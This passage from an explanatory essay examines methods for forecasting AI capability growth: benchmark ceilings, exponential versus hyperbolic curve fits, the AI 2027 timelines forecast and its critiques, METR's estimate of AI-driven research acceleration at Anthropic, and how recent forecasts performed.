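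The true maximum may also be below 100 percent, because some questions are faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* converted these scores into time horizons of 6 hours and 34 hours, but did not publish the method because nobody knew the test's maximum. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.7 if the maximum is 100 percent, but by a factor of 15 if it is 95 percent and the odds are calculated with that ceiling.

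METR's series has a similar limit at about 16 hours, although The Decoder reports that METR thinks the test could still distinguish a much stronger model from current ones. Adding harder tasks is slow. According to a comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the existing human timings took several researcher-years, and most tasks longer than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. Time-horizon series will probably keep reaching such ceilings.

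Growth can continue after one technique levels off. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 came from a temporary boost, such as reinforcement learning. When the boost ended, horizons would go back to doubling every seven months instead of every three and a half. After two years at the faster pace, they would still be about ten times longer than without the boost. On a logarithmic chart, the slowdown would look like a bend towards a plateau, and a logistic curve fitted across it would give a ceiling that does not exist. The two-part model of Ge, Bastani and Bastani has the same weakness, because its forecast assumes that no new technique follows reasoning.

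Showing that capability itself has levelled off takes much more evidence. METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so one field could stall while another had years of progress left. The best evidence would be a slowdown across many fields that lasts through several new techniques, measured on tests that still have plenty of unsolved questions. Record scores on Epoch AI's index stalled for most of the summer of 2026, but twelve weeks of data from one index is far too little to show a ceiling.

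### A ceiling without a date

There are good reasons to expect ceilings eventually. Modis argues that anything that multiplies in a finite niche must slow down as it fills the niche. Computing needs chips, electricity and money, which are all finite. The ceiling on adoption is roughly the world's population. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 14 percent of that, so their number can double at most twice more.

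Capability has no such headcount, and a finite limit can be very far away. The table shows when logistic growth that currently doubles every 131 days would reach its inflection point.

| Ceiling, compared with today's level | Time to the inflection |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.6 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 7.1 years |

Knowing that growth must stop somewhere is not enough to choose between these rows. Jin and colleagues try to be more specific by fitting logistic curves to the number of internet users and the number of transistors on graphics chips, both of which level off after 2035. The number of internet users has an obvious limit, but the ceiling for transistors comes from another curve fit, so it has the same uncertainty as the ceiling it is meant to support.

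The table also shows what ceiling a predicted inflection date implies. At this pace, an inflection within two years requires a ceiling less than about 50 times today's level. For a model with a time horizon of one working week, the ceiling would have to be below about one working year. Anyone who predicts such a plateau needs a reason why AI could handle tasks of a few months but not of several years, and that reason has to come from outside the time-horizon series.

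## Turning several fitted curves into a forecast

Several curves usually remain plausible after fitting and testing, but they give different forecast dates. Their divergence dates can't all be averaged, because exponential and logistic curves never diverge at a finite time. A forecaster can instead report when each curve crosses a stated level, how much weight each curve gets and why, and which future result would change the weights.

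The level has to be measurable. "An 80 percent time horizon of 40 hours on METR's current tasks, for a publicly released model" is a usable threshold because it fixes the success rate, the tasks and the kind of model. "Superintelligence" is not measurable, and it is doubtful whether a horizon of several years is. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months involve other people. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a three-year job alone, or that it can do one only with regular feedback from a manager, and METR has no tasks that could distinguish between these meanings.

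A nearby threshold is also safer, since Moss's three growing trends disagree far less about a one-month horizon than about 125 years.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Many AI forecasts skip the equation of the hyperbola and assume that each doubling takes a fixed fraction p of the time the last one took. If the next doubling takes D months, the later ones take pD, p²D and so on, and all of them together take

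D + pD + p²D + … = D/(1 − p)

This is the hyperbola with no offset in another form. Each doubling of a hyperbola uses up the fraction 1 − 2^(−1/q) of the time left, so the time left shrinks by the same factor every time, and so does the next doubling:

p = 2^(−1/q)

A p of 0.5 corresponds to q = 1, and a p of 0.90 to a q of about 6.6.

The same sum gives the date of any threshold. Reaching M times today's level takes n = log₂ M doublings, which together last D(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) months, or nD if p is 1. The table uses D = 4 months and includes a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the one before.

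| p | q | 10 times today's level | 100 times | 1,000 times | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | – | 15 months | 35 months | 63 months | never |
| 1 (exponential) | – | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months | never |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 13 months | 23 months | 32 months | 80 months |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 12 months | 20 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 11 months | 18 months | 21 months | 27 months |

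All five curves reach the tenfold level within about four months of each other, so the choice of curve barely affects a forecast of that date. The curves differ much more on when a pole occurs, from 27 months to never. A pole also requires doubling times to shrink without limit, which is doubtful given Ord's condition on loop times.

The ratio of each doubling time to the one before, p, is hard to measure precisely enough to narrow down the date of the pole. Suppose the next doubling will take 4 months and the one six doublings earlier took 7. Then p is (4/7)^(1/6), or 0.91, and the pole is 45 months away. If the next doubling takes 5 months instead, p is 0.945 and the pole is 92 months away, so a one-month error in a single doubling time roughly doubles the estimated time left.

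### Weighting the curves

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 45 percent probability to the exponential, 45 percent to the curve with p = 0.90 and 10 percent to the curve that slows down. By month 24 only the p = 0.90 curve has reached 100 times today's level, so the chance of reaching that level by then is 45 percent. By month 30 the exponential has reached it too, and the chance is 90 percent. In practice each curve gives a range of dates rather than a single one, which smooths out these jumps.

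The weight given to each curve can start from how well the curve predicted data not used to fit it. A forecaster can then adjust the weights by judging whether each curve has a plausible mechanism, and should publish any adjustment and the reason for it.

The forecaster should also say in advance what evidence would change the weights, which in this example is the doubling time. At 100 times today's level, it is still 4 months on the exponential, but about 2 months on the p = 0.90 curve and 7.5 months on the slowing one. Suppose the forecaster then measures a doubling time close to 2 months, and judges that result four times as likely under p = 0.90 as under the exponential and practically impossible under the slowing curve. The weights become 80 percent for p = 0.90, 20 percent for the exponential and 0 percent for the slowing curve.

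### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a forecast of this kind. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as a system that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget.

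Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends METR's 80 percent time horizon. It starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland assigned probabilities of 45 percent to exponential growth, 45 percent to superexponential growth and 10 percent to slower growth, and Jurkovic assigned 50, 40 and 10 percent. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, so p is 0.90 and the pole comes 45 months after the start, in December 2028.

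They disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. The table shows how much this disagreement matters on each curve, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. It leaves out their later adjustments for cost, speed, unreleased models and AI's help with research.

| Horizon required | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 45 months | 29 months |
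| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (upper end of Lifland's range) | 104 months | 41 months |

On the exponential, raising the threshold from 10 years to 1,200 years delays the forecast by two and a half years. On the curve with a pole, it adds only four months because the pole is so close. The starting level doesn't affect the date of the pole either, since D/(1 − p) contains only the doubling time and p. Taken literally, this curve would still put the pole in December 2028 if the starting horizon were one second.

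With all the adjustments, both forecasters' medians for this method were in 2027, with 80 percent intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. It was good practice to define a threshold, publish their weights and give wide ranges, but they kept the 10 percent fixed. With the same starting point, 15 percent would put the pole in September 2027 and 5 percent in September 2032.

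### What titotal objected to

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the model, including the reasons given for its superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to METR's faster doubling time since 2024 and argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10 percent rule, the one-month step should take about 63 percent as long as the one-day step. titotal doubted that the longer step would be easier for AI models, which learn from examples, because far more tutorials exist for short tasks. The recent speed-up could also have been a move to a faster exponential, and either way it did not support this particular curve.

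titotal also ran the model backwards. Its central curves did not match METR's earlier horizons, and it implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than Jurkovic estimated. To show how weakly the data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two superexponential curves with three constants each. Both fit past data almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other was still at a few months.

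The forecast team's reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, agrees that many trajectories fit the data and says a bug caused most of the model's failure when run backward. The model was supposed to raise AI's boost to research gradually. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, a boost that grows from 1.1 times to 8.5 times should be 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug made the median forecast about nine months later.

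Together, the corrections and improvements, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. This is a large change for a forecast only months old, but the new median is well inside the original interval, which is a good argument for publishing intervals. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

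They did not concede on the curve. They called their original thinking about it underdeveloped, but said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45 percent.

### Whether the horizon has to become infinite

Their main reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, since there is no length at which it stops succeeding. If such an AI arrives on a finite date, the horizon has to pass every finite level by then, which an exponential cannot do. They add that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can handle a 1,000-year task probably has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new knowledge.

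The conclusion doesn't quite follow for METR's measure, which depends on the AI's success rate regardless of how well people do. Suppose people complete 20 percent of ten-year projects and an AI completes 40 percent. The AI is better, but its 50 percent horizon is shorter than ten years. The argument holds for the human-relative horizon.

A physicist commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calls superexponential trends "unphysical" and prefers the exponential as the default. Such a curve can describe growth for a limited period, though, as hyperbolas did for population. A commenter under the team's reply raises a more specific concern, that tasks beyond 12 or 48 hours might need abilities that shorter tasks don't test. Progress could then stall at some task length before speeding up again.

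Even a sound version of the argument would not determine the date. Any p below 1 makes the horizon infinite at some finite date, but with D = 4 months and p = 0.99 that date is 33 years away. The horizon could also grow exponentially for a decade and then jump to infinity with a single model. The team's claim also concerns growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If reaching the pole takes a millionfold increase, it is 6 years away when effective compute grows tenfold a year and almost 13 years away when it grows threefold.

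According to METR's January 2026 note, there is a good argument for an infinite horizon and for superexponential growth "eventually". The note then discusses the team's newer model, in which a setting called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" controls how quickly doublings get easier. The model is "highly sensitive" to this setting, which can move the arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to determine its value.

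That newer model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced in December 2025, had already put the median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the April forecast, mostly because it better modelled how AI speeds up research. Even after this large improvement, changing the shape of the curve could still move the forecast by 22 years.

### Evidence from inside an AI company

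Since fitting can't determine which curve is right, it makes sense to look directly for evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with internal Anthropic data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI's help with the research.

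The number rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, though the unreleased models make that reading much harder to support.

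According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

It is still the best direct evidence for feedback. Growth can speed up without feedback if a company keeps buying more chips, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to curves that accelerate. But a doubled pace is compatible with very different futures. The table shows progress in "old years", each equal to a year's progress at the earlier pace.

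| Months from now | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles after every 2 old years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 24 | 4 | 6 | infinite |

All three columns start at twice the old pace. The last two are identical for the first 18 months, but only one of them has a pole, which comes six months after that. METR's estimate is a single ratio between two periods, and telling these columns apart would take several more such measurements with much smaller errors.

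Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that naively compounding METR's result implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The post also explains what sustaining that pace requires. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so to double overall progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, alongside computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.

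Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so this speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, although METR considers those answers very weak evidence. The naive extrapolation therefore requires AI's contribution to grow much faster than the difficulty of research. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this view, which changed several times during the work.

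### How recent forecasts did

Past forecasts can also inform the weights. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had been too low (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: METR's 80 percent horizon at 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
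| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: an AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | An AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts despite the flaws in its curve. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment have also held up.

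Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

Todd attributes the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, which often led Todd to choose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If one trend doubles every 7 months and the other every 3.5, they give 8-fold and 64-fold growth after 21 months. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 23-fold, which matches neither trend. Reporting both numbers with their weights would have been more informative, and easier to update once the faster trend continued.

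These misses are a reason to put less weight on slow curves. They are weak evidence for a pole, because one lasting change to a faster exponential in 2024 would have produced the same misses. The forecasts also overlap heavily, so 18 months of them provide only a few independent tests.

A total can grow at an accelerating rate without any feedback if its faster-growing part makes up a rising share of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

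Suppose one company has revenue of 9 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, 181, 1,243 and 10,729, so its yearly growth rises from 3.7-fold to 8.6-fold even though each company grows at a constant rate. A hyperbola fitted to the total would reach infinity at a finite date, but the total can never grow more than tenfold in a year.

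Todd also said the deciding test would be whether Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the revenue. Anthropic grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which is a rate of 4.7-fold a year. One quarter isn't conclusive, but it points away from acceleration.

### Checking a published date

1. Find out what the series measures, and whether its definition, tasks or sources changed along the way.
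2. Check which constants the forecaster fixed in advance, especially q or p. Change p by 0.05 and recalculate D/(1 − p).
3. Ask whether the best date lies inside the search range, and whether its uncertainty range has an upper end.
4. Make sure that the rival curves had a fair chance, with the same data, the same scale and the same error measure.
5. Look for forecasts of later data. A curve that has only ever matched its own training data has passed a very easy test.
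6. Drop the newest point, then start the series a year later, and see how far the date moves.
7. Replace the pole with a measurable threshold that the curve crosses within a year or two, and compare that date with the exponential's.
8. Look for the result that would make the forecaster abandon the date. If there isn't one, ignore the date.
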